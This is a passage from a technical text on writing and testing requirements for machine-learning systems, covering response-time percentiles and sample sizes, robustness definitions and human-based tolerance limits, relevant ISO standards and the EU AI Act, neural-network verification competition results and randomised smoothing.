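The device scenario sets numeric limits, but not on what the visitor experiences. The 30% cap on processor use is meant "to ensure reasonable response time", but a model could stay under the cap and still take ten seconds to name a flower. A model that exceeded the cap for only a fifth of a second might be acceptable. The 512 MB memory limit is also flawed because it equals the loaned device's entire memory, so a model that used all of it would pass the test and leave nothing for the operating system.

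If waiting time matters to the garden, the requirement should limit it and fix the conditions that affect it. For example, *on the loaned device, with visitors taking up to six photographs a minute, at least 99% of photographs receive a name within 2 seconds.* If any of these elements were left out, a system could pass the test and still keep visitors waiting too long.

| Element | In the flower app | What can go wrong without it |
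|---|---|---|
| Hardware | the loaned device, with the camera and map running | the developer measures on a fast workstation |
| Load | up to six photographs a minute | a single request never has to wait behind another |
| Input mix | photographs of the sizes and subjects that visitors really take | small test images are quicker to process |
| Percentile | at least 99% of requests | a good average hides long delays |
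| Limit | 2 seconds from pressing the button to seeing the name | no result can fail the test |

The response-time limit should specify when timing starts and stops, which would have mattered in the Thai clinics, where uploads were slow. The team should also count unanswered requests as violations, since otherwise dropping the slowest requests could improve the score. For a language model, the input mix has to cover the lengths of both prompts and answers, and the team may want separate limits for the time to first token and the time to the complete answer. Energy limits need the same details about hardware, load and inputs.

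How many requests must the tester time? Suppose the system is not good enough, so that at most 99% of requests meet the limit. The probability that n independent requests all meet it is then at most 0.99ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the system is good enough, the tester wants such a lucky run to have a probability of no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The tester therefore needs 299 requests without a violation, or 473 if the plan allows one. If the requirement is that 99.9% of requests meet the limit, the tester needs 2,995 requests without a violation.

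A run of 299 requests is the shortest test that supports the claim, but good systems can often fail it. A system that meets the limit on 99.5% of requests comfortably satisfies the requirement, but has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 requests without a violation. A team that expects a narrow margin should plan a longer test that permits a few violations.

The test plan must be fixed before testing starts. If a tester repeats a failed run and accepts the first one with no slow requests, a system with exactly 99% of requests inside the limit has about a 14% chance of passing within three attempts, compared with 5% in a single attempt. It is just as important that the requests be independent. Slow requests tend to cluster, for instance while the device installs an update, so 299 photographs in a row on one quiet morning are much weaker evidence than 299 spread over many devices and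 days.

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives a general form to requirements like these. A specification consists of evaluation data, a list of measures (which may include accuracy, response time and cost) and a threshold for each. Before release, the system goes through a "validation gate", a procedure that accepts or rejects it after looking at a finite sample. The gate is statistically sound at level δ if

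Pr[accept | the system does not meet the specification] ≤ δ.

The run of 299 requests is such a gate with δ = 0.05, and so is the rule about the upper bound on the drop. The app's original blur test is not, because it doesn't limit the chance of accepting a model that loses too much. Alenezi's definition only covers wrong acceptances, so a gate that rejected every system would be sound. A team therefore also has to consider how often a gate would reject a good system.

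### From the system to the component

The garden's requirement concerns the whole app, but the people who train the model may work in another department or another company. They need requirements that they can check on the model alone. Lewis and colleagues encountered this problem when they compiled their list of properties. They began with 163 entries from three ISO standards and two research papers and merged them into 80 groups. Two software engineers and two data scientists then decided where each group belonged:

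- Developers can test 44 groups on the learned component itself.
- 65 groups are properties of the whole system that place requirements on the component. Forty of these are also among the 44 above, including time behaviour and fairness.
- 10 groups concern only the system, and testers can check them nowhere else.

The boundaries are not obvious. The four researchers agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and settled their differences by discussion. They unanimously removed scalability, a borderline case, because they considered it a property of the system rather than the model. Yet it was among the ten properties practitioners mentioned most often when asked what they test in models.

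Their clearest example is co-existence, which ISO defines as a product's ability to work efficiently while sharing resources with other products, "without detrimental impact on any other product". A model developer can't test this alone, because the result depends on the other products. But the system's designers can derive limits on the model's memory and response time from it, which the developer can test. The flower app's memory requirement lacks this derivation. If the operating system, camera and map together need 350 MB, the model's limit should be 162 MB at most, and preferably less, to leave a reserve.

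Percentile limits on response time can't simply be added up across components the way memory limits can. Suppose the designers divide the 2 seconds among the camera software, the model and the display, and each exceeds its share in up to 1% of requests. In the worst case these are different requests, so the app could be late in up to 3% of all requests. To be certain that the app is on time in 99% of requests, the designers have to divide the permitted 1% as well as the 2 seconds. If each part may be late in only a third of 1% of requests, whoever tests the model needs 898 timings without a violation instead of 299.

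Correctness and robustness are much harder to divide up. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use an older formula from requirements engineering to explain why:

D, S ⊨ R.

The requirement R follows if the system meets its specification S and a set of assumptions D about its surroundings holds. For example, R might be that a car must let pedestrians cross safely. The designers give a learned component the task of detecting people and an ordinary program the task of braking when someone is detected, and they assume that the crossing is visible. With a learned component, S is incomplete and parts of D remain unstated, so the designers cannot be sure that R follows.

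Bennaceur and colleagues searched for failures in a driving simulator, varying the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction as well as the weather. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. Designers can respond to such a failure by improving the system, rewording the requirement or narrowing the assumptions, such as by ruling out driving in extreme fog. Narrowing the assumptions needs the most scrutiny because it excludes the failure from the specification without changing the car. Ruling out fog is reasonable if the car can recognise fog and stop, but assuming that there are no children would be unacceptable.

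Engineers who build such systems also find the division hard. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one of them said that the full driving software had only high-level measures such as safety and comfort, "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification". Another described running several detection algorithms in parallel on different sensors, so that no single one had to meet an unrealistic target. If two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same one only 0.25% of the time. But fog or darkness may cause both to fail at once, and the combined miss rate could then be close to 5%. Engineers therefore have to test how often the detectors fail together, as well as setting a requirement for each one.

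### What standards and European law require

International standards define shared terms for such requirements, but the people writing the requirements choose the numerical values. The main standard for the properties of AI-based systems is ISO/IEC 25059, which extends the general software quality model in ISO/IEC 25010. Its first edition appeared in June 2023, and European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in August 2024 as EN ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO, *Software engineering*, 2024).

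A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is in preparation. National bodies voted on the draft, *Software engineering* (2025) from the European standards committee CEN, between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. arc42's undated reference page, *ISO/IEC 25059*, already lists a final draft, but CEN gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date. On that timetable, the 2023 edition remains current in December 2026.

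The draft places robustness under reliability and defines it as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances". No one can test "any circumstances", so a team has to list specific conditions, such as three levels of blur and a missing colour channel. The draft covers efficiency as "performance efficiency", which comprises time behaviour, resource utilisation and capacity. The new edition adds environmental sustainability, which it defines as a state in which the ecosystem continues to function for present and future generations. This describes the planet, so a team testing software needs a narrower measure, such as the energy used per request. A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058 of 2024, gives guidance on measurement. A working group has drafted its replacement, which ISO lists as *Systems and software engineering*.

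The older document on testing is ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, *Software and systems engineering* (ISO, November 2020). It is a technical report, so its guidance is not binding. It identifies the lack of a test oracle as the main challenge in testing AI-based systems. It has chapters on specifications and acceptance criteria, but none of its headings mentions efficiency.

In November 2025 ISO published a technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, under the title *Artificial intelligence* (2025). It looks like a successor to the earlier report, and a standards catalogue links the two, but ISO has not declared the report replaced, and in mid-2026 its page still listed the report as published. The specification goes further than the report by setting requirements. Organisations that follow it must test and document their work according to ISO's general software testing standards,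 and must choose their tests by first identifying risks and ranking them by likelihood and severity. It also adds two stages between unit testing and integration testing, one for data quality and one for the model.

TS 42119-2 addresses efficiency indirectly. It suggests using the properties in ISO 25010 and 25059 as checklists for finding risks, and these include time behaviour and resource use. It also gives performance testing as an example of a test that can be run on both a single unit and the complete system. But a team that sees no risk in slowness could follow the document without setting a time limit.

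Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, sets robustness requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Providers must design these systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must state each system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for which the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans, and must withstand attempts to manipulate them. The article sets no thresholds and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

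Article 15 does not require a system to be fast or economical. Slowness could still breach it where a system's purpose depends on speed, as when a braking system detects a pedestrian too late, but otherwise a slow and expensive system that gives correct answers would comply. Elsewhere, the Act calls for standards to reduce the energy consumption of high-risk systems and obliges providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models consume, but neither provision sets a limit.

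The Act as passed in 2024 made Article 15 apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025, would postpone this to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Each provider's deadline therefore depends on the amendment's final form. The European standard meant to give the article technical content, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, was still a draft in December 2025.

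Until such standards exist, providers have to rely on guidance such as the guide to the robustness requirements from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025). The guide, last revised on 10 December 2025, grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme for trying out the new rules and is not legally binding. Providers who follow it set robustness goals and measures, plan and run experiments, analyse and interpret the results, and then decide whether the system is robust enough.

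The guide covers efficiency in more detail than the law does because AESIA treats it as part of robustness. AESIA reasons that a system short of memory or processing power may also become less reliable. It therefore recommends that providers test on hardware that exactly replicates the final installation. Such a test would have shown the Brazilian team earlier that the servers had no GPUs. In one worked example, the provider of a system that ranks employees for promotion worries that slow processing could leave someone with an outdated score and a lower place in the ranking. The provider sets targets for the time per evaluation and the number of evaluations per second, specifies minimum hardware, and records both measures in operation. The example includes most elements of a good efficiency requirement, but AESIA gives no figures and does not specify a percentile.

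Other parts of the guide should be used with care. AESIA suggests "joules per watt" as an intuitive measure of energy efficiency, but a joule per watt is a second, which is a unit of time. In another example, a system that detects false complaints has to give stable answers when testers replace 5% of the words at random. A random replacement can change what a complaint means, and then the answer should change too. The example also sets no limit on the share of answers that may change.

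The advice on failed tests is more troubling. If a system is not robust enough, AESIA tells providers to go back and make changes until it reaches its goal, and the changes it lists include revising the measures, the experiments or the analysis. Sometimes the experiment was at fault. But a provider who keeps revising the test until the system passes has the same problem as the tester who repeats a run of 299 requests until one run has no failures. For the final attempt to count as evidence, the provider would need fresh data and a criterion fixed in advance.

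Some assessment schemes leave out efficiency. *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, October 2025) lists 21 checks for five non-functional properties that recur in major guidelines and regulations, including the AI Act: reliability, transparency, fairness, privacy and robustness. A flower-identification app could therefore pass all 21 checks even if it took a minute to name each rose.

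## How much change a robust system must tolerate

A robustness requirement must specify which changes a system should tolerate and how large they can be. The flower app's requirement covered blurred photographs but did not give a number for the "maximum blur". If the limit is too low, a model can pass the test and still fail on ordinary photographs, while too high a limit requires it to name flowers that no one could recognise. Engineers can define the limit as a small numerical distance from the original input, a list of realistic conditions, or the range of change that people tolerate.

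### A small numerical distance

A computer stores a photograph as a long list of numbers, so a tester can calculate how far apart two photographs are. Zhang and colleagues give the name local robustness to the rule that a small enough change must not alter the answer. A model h is locally robust at an input x if, for every x′,

‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ δ implies h(x) = h(x′).

Here δ is the largest distance allowed and p stands for the way of measuring it. Three choices are common:

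- p = 0 counts how many of the numbers differ.
- p = 2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- p = ∞ is the largest difference in any single number.

The choice matters. Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and change it in two ways:

| Change | p = 0 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
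| Every number rises by 2/255 | 150,528 | 3.04 | 0.008 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

Few people would notice either change. The slight brightening is the larger change when p = 2, but the single white pixel is more than 100 times larger when p = ∞. A value of δ can therefore be interpreted only if the requirement also states p.

Local robustness concerns one input, and a model can have it at one photograph and lack it at the next. Global robustness covers all inputs. For all x and x′,

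‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ δ implies h(x) − h(x′) ≤ ε.

Here h(x) is best read as a score, such as the model's confidence that a photograph shows a rose, and ε is the largest permitted difference in that score. The definition must permit some difference because a chain of tiny changes can turn any photograph into any other. A model that always gave neighbouring photographs the same label would therefore give every photograph the same label.

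These definitions are exact enough for mathematical proof, and they cover every change within the limit, including those an attacker would pick. But the distances correspond poorly to what people see. Researchers often try to choose δ so that the change is invisible, and even that takes an experiment. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which people rarely spotted very small manipulations but did much better at 8/255, which the researchers considered possibly too noticeable for a successful attack.

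A limit that allows only invisible changes excludes most of the image changes a camera encounters outdoors. Frost on the lens or a low sun changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a model that is perfectly robust within that limit may still fail in these conditions.

### Lists of realistic conditions

Engineers can instead start from what might go wrong in the place where the system will be used. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*, using Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), a safety method that began in the chemical industry. They divided the path from the light source to the software into seven parts and described these with 52 parameters, such as light intensity. Then they combined each parameter with 17 guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", and asked experts what each of the 884 combinations could mean in practice. "More"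 light intensity suggests an overexposed image. A regular pattern in the positions of objects suggests a row of identical objects that the software confuses with one another. The work took a year and produced 947 entries.

A team then keeps the entries that apply to its own task. For stereo vision, which estimates distances from two cameras, six experts kept 289 entries, rejected 552 and could not judge the other 106 from the available test images. They searched three widely used test sets for the 289 hazards and found no more than 76 (26%) in any one set.

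The listed hazards make the task harder. Six stereo-vision algorithms had error rates 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the hazardous areas as in the images overall. Randomly placed areas of the same size had roughly average error rates, so their size does not explain the difference.

A checklist identifies changes to test but does not set their size. "More light than expected" could mean a bright afternoon or a headlight pointed straight at the lens. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each fault of a car's camera a few levels, such as normal, low and high. These levels are based on expert advice and on the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. Each permitted combination of levels becomes a set of conditions, and the requirement states what the model must do under them.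 In the paper's example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the model must correctly locate pedestrians on or near it under all the conditions in a named set.

This makes clear which conditions a test has covered, but engineers need to define the levels independently of the model, such as by the length and depth of the scratches on a lens. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe a "low" degree of lens scratching as one that the AI can tolerate. If engineers define the level this way, a model cannot fail a test at that level.

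The number of fault combinations is also a problem. Shahbeigi and colleagues sort the faults into five groups and find 252 feasible combinations when they treat each group separately. If faults from all five groups can occur together, as with a scratched lens in poor light, there are up to 81 million. Their position paper does not test the proposal, and it leaves the choice of the most important combinations to future work.

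Some changes that are easy to program do not belong on the list of changes a robust system must tolerate. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) collected perturbations from the literature and removed those that did not produce valid driving images. It criticises an earlier tool for rotating and skewing images in ways that do not correspond to real driving.

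Regulators face the same choices, since the EU's AI Act requires robustness without specifying which disturbances a system must withstand. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) calls for an exhaustive list of perturbations for each field of use and supports guidance on acceptable thresholds that accounts for each system's risks. Such lists would help, but nobody can prove that a list is exhaustive, and Zendel and colleagues do not consider even their list of 947 entries final.

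### The range that people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set the limit by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, on the principle that a change which does not affect people's answers should not affect the model's either. They used the hazard checklist to choose the kinds of change. Of 50 image transformations in two software libraries, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They kept eight, each representing a different hazard.

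To compare frost with blur, they needed one scale for both. The settings of the software cannot provide it, because the same increase in brightness can reveal an object in a dark photograph and hide it in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing formula that estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives. They define the visual change as

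Δᵥ = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

and set it to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture. A value of 1 means that no visual information is left. One altered photograph of a car scored 0.985. According to Hu and colleagues, people have no trouble recognising the car in it, but ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition model, failed to.

They then define two requirements, each with its own limit on Δᵥ:

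- **Correctness-preservation:** the model must be at least as accurate on photographs altered up to the limit t_c as on the originals. The tester needs labels, meaning the correct answers.
- **Prediction-preservation:** the model must keep its original answer as often for photographs altered up to the limit t_p as it does for barely altered ones. The tester needs no labels.

A small example from the paper shows how the two requirements differ. ResNet50 correctly recognised one of three original photographs and two of six brightened versions. Its accuracy was one third both times, so it met the first requirement, even though that accuracy is low. It failed the second because it kept its original answer for only five of the six brightened photographs, compared with all three of the least altered ones.

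Both requirements concern averages. Unlike local robustness, they allow a model to fail on particular photographs as long as it does well enough overall.

To find the limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and then chose "car" or "not car". Each of the eight transformations had 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs. Five people judged each photograph, giving 80,000 answers in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The limit for each transformation is the amount of visual change at which people's accuracy, or the consistency of their answers, fell by a statistically significant amount.

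| Transformation | Limit for correctness | Limit for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian (random) noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Change of red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.) For frost, a model's accuracy must therefore not fall for visual changes up to 0.84, and its answers must stay the same for changes up to 0.91. These changes are very large compared with the invisible ones in most work on local robustness.

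As in the flower app's blur test, statistical significance depends on sample size. A smaller experiment would make the tolerated range look wider, which would make the requirement for the model stricter. Researchers could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a drop in human accuracy matters.

### Checking a model against the range

Hu and colleagues tested ResNet50 on 200 batches of 50 photographs with random noise inside the tolerated range. Its accuracy on the car question fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a mean drop of 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. Since the requirement permits no drop, the 95% upper bound on the drop has to be zero or less. It was

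0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145.

The test did not show that the model complies. Hu and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 "does not satisfy" the requirement, which goes further than this calculation allows. To show a violation, the lower bound would have to be above zero, and it was

0.0045 − 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ −0.0055.

By this calculation, the true effect of the noise could be a loss of almost 1.5 percentage points or a gain of half a point. The result for prediction-preservation was equally inconclusive, with a mean drop of 0.0011 and a standard deviation of 0.0045.

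However, the calculation probably overstates the uncertainty. The published procedure uses the standard deviation across batches, which measures how much the result varies between sets of 50 photographs. The average of 200 batches is much more certain. If the batches were independent, its standard error would be about 0.0061 / √200 ≈ 0.0004, and a drop of 0.0045 would be clear evidence of a very small violation.

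Requiring no drop is also a poor criterion. A model whose true accuracy stayed the same would pass only about 5% of the time, however many photographs the tester used, because the upper bound on the drop would fall to zero only by chance. Allowing some drop solves this, as it did for the flower app. If a loss of 2 percentage points were acceptable, ResNet50 would pass even with the larger estimate of uncertainty.

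Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Passing is hard, so these failures are weak evidence about how reliable the models were, and the measured drops in accuracy are more informative. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for training and testing image recognition, the models lost between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very low-resolution pictures, they lost between 0.8 and 8 points. Several ImageNet models kept their answers slightly more often than the prediction requirement specified, but not by enough to pass with 95% confidence.

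Testing both requirements revealed an instability that testing accuracy alone would have missed. Of the seven models tested on compressed CIFAR-10 pictures, the one with the second-smallest loss of accuracy was the worst at keeping its answers.

### Whether people are the right standard

The limits apply only to one task and one kind of picture, so a team with a new camera or task would need to measure new limits with new participants. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the correctness limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for frost and from 0.94 to 0.60 for JPEG compression. The limits seem more stable within one collection. Two random subsets, each with 60% of the ImageNet pictures, gave curves similar to those from the full experiment. But this check was lenient, because the full experiment included both subsets and the subsets shared many pictures.

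Which people take part and how long they look also matter. The 200-millisecond limit is meant to make the comparison with a machine fair, but a driver can often watch an approaching car for several seconds and may recognise it through heavier frost. For eye disease, the participants would have to be specialists. The requirement does not apply where people cannot see, so a separate safety requirement is needed for cases such as fog hiding a pedestrian, when a car still has to slow down or stop.

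Human limits can also be too lenient for a machine. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, ran a larger experiment with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of image damage and 16 categories of object. Under Gaussian noise, the three best of 21 models were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A requirement that stopped at the human limit would not have tested this ability. However, none of the models, all from 2024 or earlier, matched human accuracy over the whole scale, and the gap was largest for blur.

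Shen and colleagues also replaced the single cut-off with a curve that shows accuracy at every level of visual change. They summarise the comparison with people as

index = 1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the model's) / (area under the human curve).

An index of 1 means that the model is at least as accurate as people at every level. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.57 for glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, and 0.77 after brief further training on damaged pictures. Developers can therefore use the human limits as a target for training as well as for testing.

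In the larger experiment, five kinds of blur affected people almost identically, as did four kinds of noise, so testing people on one kind could make it unnecessary to test them on the others in its class. Models still need a separate test for each kind, since heavy Gaussian noise harmed them more than equally heavy uniform noise. VIF applies only to changes in pixel values, so it cannot measure a rotation or a different camera angle.

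### Other tasks and language

Recognising a car is simpler than finding every pedestrian in a street. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to object detection by dividing the task into locating an object and then naming it. Precision, the share of a model's detections that are right, divides in the same way:

precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of naming what was located.

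Participants do each part separately, and reusing the results for related tasks can reduce the time for the experiments by a third. The supplement, *Reliability Requirements*, proves that a model which meets the requirement for each part also meets the combined one. A model can meet the combined requirement without meeting both separate ones, because a gain in one part can offset a loss in the other. If noise lowers the precision of locating from 0.90 to 0.88 but raises that of naming from 0.80 to 0.83, the product rises from 0.72 to 0.73.

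Separate results also help a team choose a model. Two models that detected people both scored 0.39 overall. One came closer to meeting the requirement for locating people (0.81 versus 0.77, where 1 means fully met), and the other came closer for naming them (0.84 versus 0.73).

Deciding how much change a system must tolerate is harder for text, because VIF does not apply and the number of changed characters is a poor substitute. Changing one letter to turn "now" into "not" can reverse an instruction, while a reader may still understand a sentence with six misspelled words. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) describes tests of language models at three levels of typing errors, set at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on the scale of a program that simulates typing mistakes. The researchers had people judge whether the altered prompts kept their meaning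 and remained readable. They treat 0.7 as a severe stress test, since errors at that level may destroy information the task requires.

A single limit would probably not suit all kinds of text either. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typing errors in 20% of characters changed 28% of a small model's answers on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The same rate of errors changed at most 3% of its answers about the urgency of medical cases, because the descriptions contained several clues, and enough survived. People might show a similar difference. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same questions with more and more typing errors and record when their answers began to worsen.

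## What can be proved about robustness and running cost

A test checks a requirement on some of the inputs it applies to, while a proof covers all of them. Suppose a tester checks local robustness on 299 random photographs within the permitted distance of the original, and the system's answer never changes. By the same calculation as for response times, this shows with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the nearby photographs change the answer. But an attacker needs only one photograph that changes it, and only a proof can show that there are none.

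### A proof for a network with two units

Imagine a tiny network that uses two measurements of a flower, x₁ and x₂, to decide whether it is a rose. It answers "rose" if this score is positive:

s = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. A flower with x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5 scores 0.25. If each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Could errors of this size change the answer?

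The simplest way to find out is to calculate interval bounds, which means passing the ranges through the network one operation at a time:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7.
- The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.05.

This does not show whether the score can fall below zero, because the calculation does not identify any measurements for which it does. In fact, no such measurements exist, because x₁ would have to be 0.9 in one unit and 1.1 in the other. Interval bounds treat the units separately, so they do not account for x₁ having the same value in both.

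An exact analysis keeps it. Both units receive positive numbers over the whole range, so ReLU changes nothing and the score simplifies to

s = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5.

This is lowest at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, where it equals 0.05. The score stays positive, so the network outputs "rose" for every permitted measurement.

Exact analysis is harder in larger networks because many units can be either zero or positive within the range, and each combination has its own formula. Thirty such units can produce more than a billion combinations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact ("complete") methods, which always determine whether a harmful change exists, from conservative ("incomplete") methods, which may fail to prove that no harmful change exists even when none does. Interval bounds are fast to compute but incomplete.

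Many tools combine the two by calculating quick bounds and dividing the range wherever the bounds are too loose, a technique called branch and bound. In the example, dividing the range of x₁ at 0.95 and 1.0 gives minimum scores of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.05. All three are positive, so interval bounds now prove the result too.

### What current tools can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verification tools performed in July 2026. In each case, a tool had to prove within a time limit that a network satisfied a given property, or find a counterexample (an input that violates the property). The main track had 3,373 cases with an average limit of about 140 seconds. Its networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million.

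The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases, or 94%. It uses branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its results varied considerably between benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
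| Image classification with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification with CIFAR-100 networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification with VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first checked these properties of the aircraft networks, some cases took days and others never finished. Three tools have since solved all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case.

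The number of parameters alone does not determine how hard it is to prove a network robust. Some of the VGG16 cases changed only a single pixel, which leaves few units undecided even in a very large network. The vision transformers are much smaller, but every pixel could change, and their internal operations are harder to bound than ReLU. The designers of the transformer cases had also removed those that a quick method could prove.

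Incomplete methods achieved much less. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries quick bounds without dividing the problem. It solved 1,551 cases (46%) but produced only 544 proofs, while the winner produced 1,982.

The 94% cannot be used to predict how often verification would succeed on a developer's own model. Nearly a third of the cases came from the sentence benchmark, whose networks have only 30 inputs. Many of the disturbances were also tiny. In one benchmark, the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

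Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe such a network for the small CIFAR-10 pictures. It classified 57% of them correctly, and a tool could prove that 35% of all the pictures would still be classified correctly after any change of up to 8/255 per pixel value. With a limit of 2/255, a similar network classified 84% correctly, and the proven share was 66%.

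A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produces it. The organisers usually do not know the right answer to a case, so they catch a wrong proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They marked at least one answer incorrect for eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, although this count includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Another tool, SobolBox, searches for violations and reports the property as proved if it finds no sign of one. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the tool earned full marks on two benchmarks. Rounding can also make proofs unreliable, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that other software can check.

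### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with models of any size and design because it only needs to run them. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model f on each, and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + ε) = c], where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

A small change to the input barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the probabilities cannot change much either. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class and p_B an upper bound on that of any other. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its answer for every change with a straight-line distance below

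R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If p_B is simply 1 − p_A, this becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

That is a small change. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers a uniform brightening of only about 0.4/255.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They allowed at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that was too large. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per photograph. The largest radius that can be certified grows slowly with the number of runs. If every copy receives the same answer, it is about 2.5σ with 1,000 runs and about 3.8σ with 100,000.

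Noise also reduces accuracy. The smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of photographs, and both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With more noise, it was right and certified to a radius of 3 on 12%. The guarantee applies to g, not to the original model, so a developer who wants it must deploy the smoothed version, which runs the original model repeatedly for each prediction.

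Researchers have reduced this computation in several ways. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that stop sampling once the estimate is stable or use fewer runs on easy inputs. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) go further and replace most of the runs with a faster check, which they calibrate on a sample of unlabelled inputs. For a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of photographs using 2,000 runs on each, while the faster check certified 56% using 51 runs on each.

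The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. Averaged over future inputs, the check has at most a 5% chance of approving an answer that an attacker has changed. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that this limit need not hold for any particular class or group. An eye clinic could therefore stay within the limit overall even if most of the wrong approvals were for older patients.

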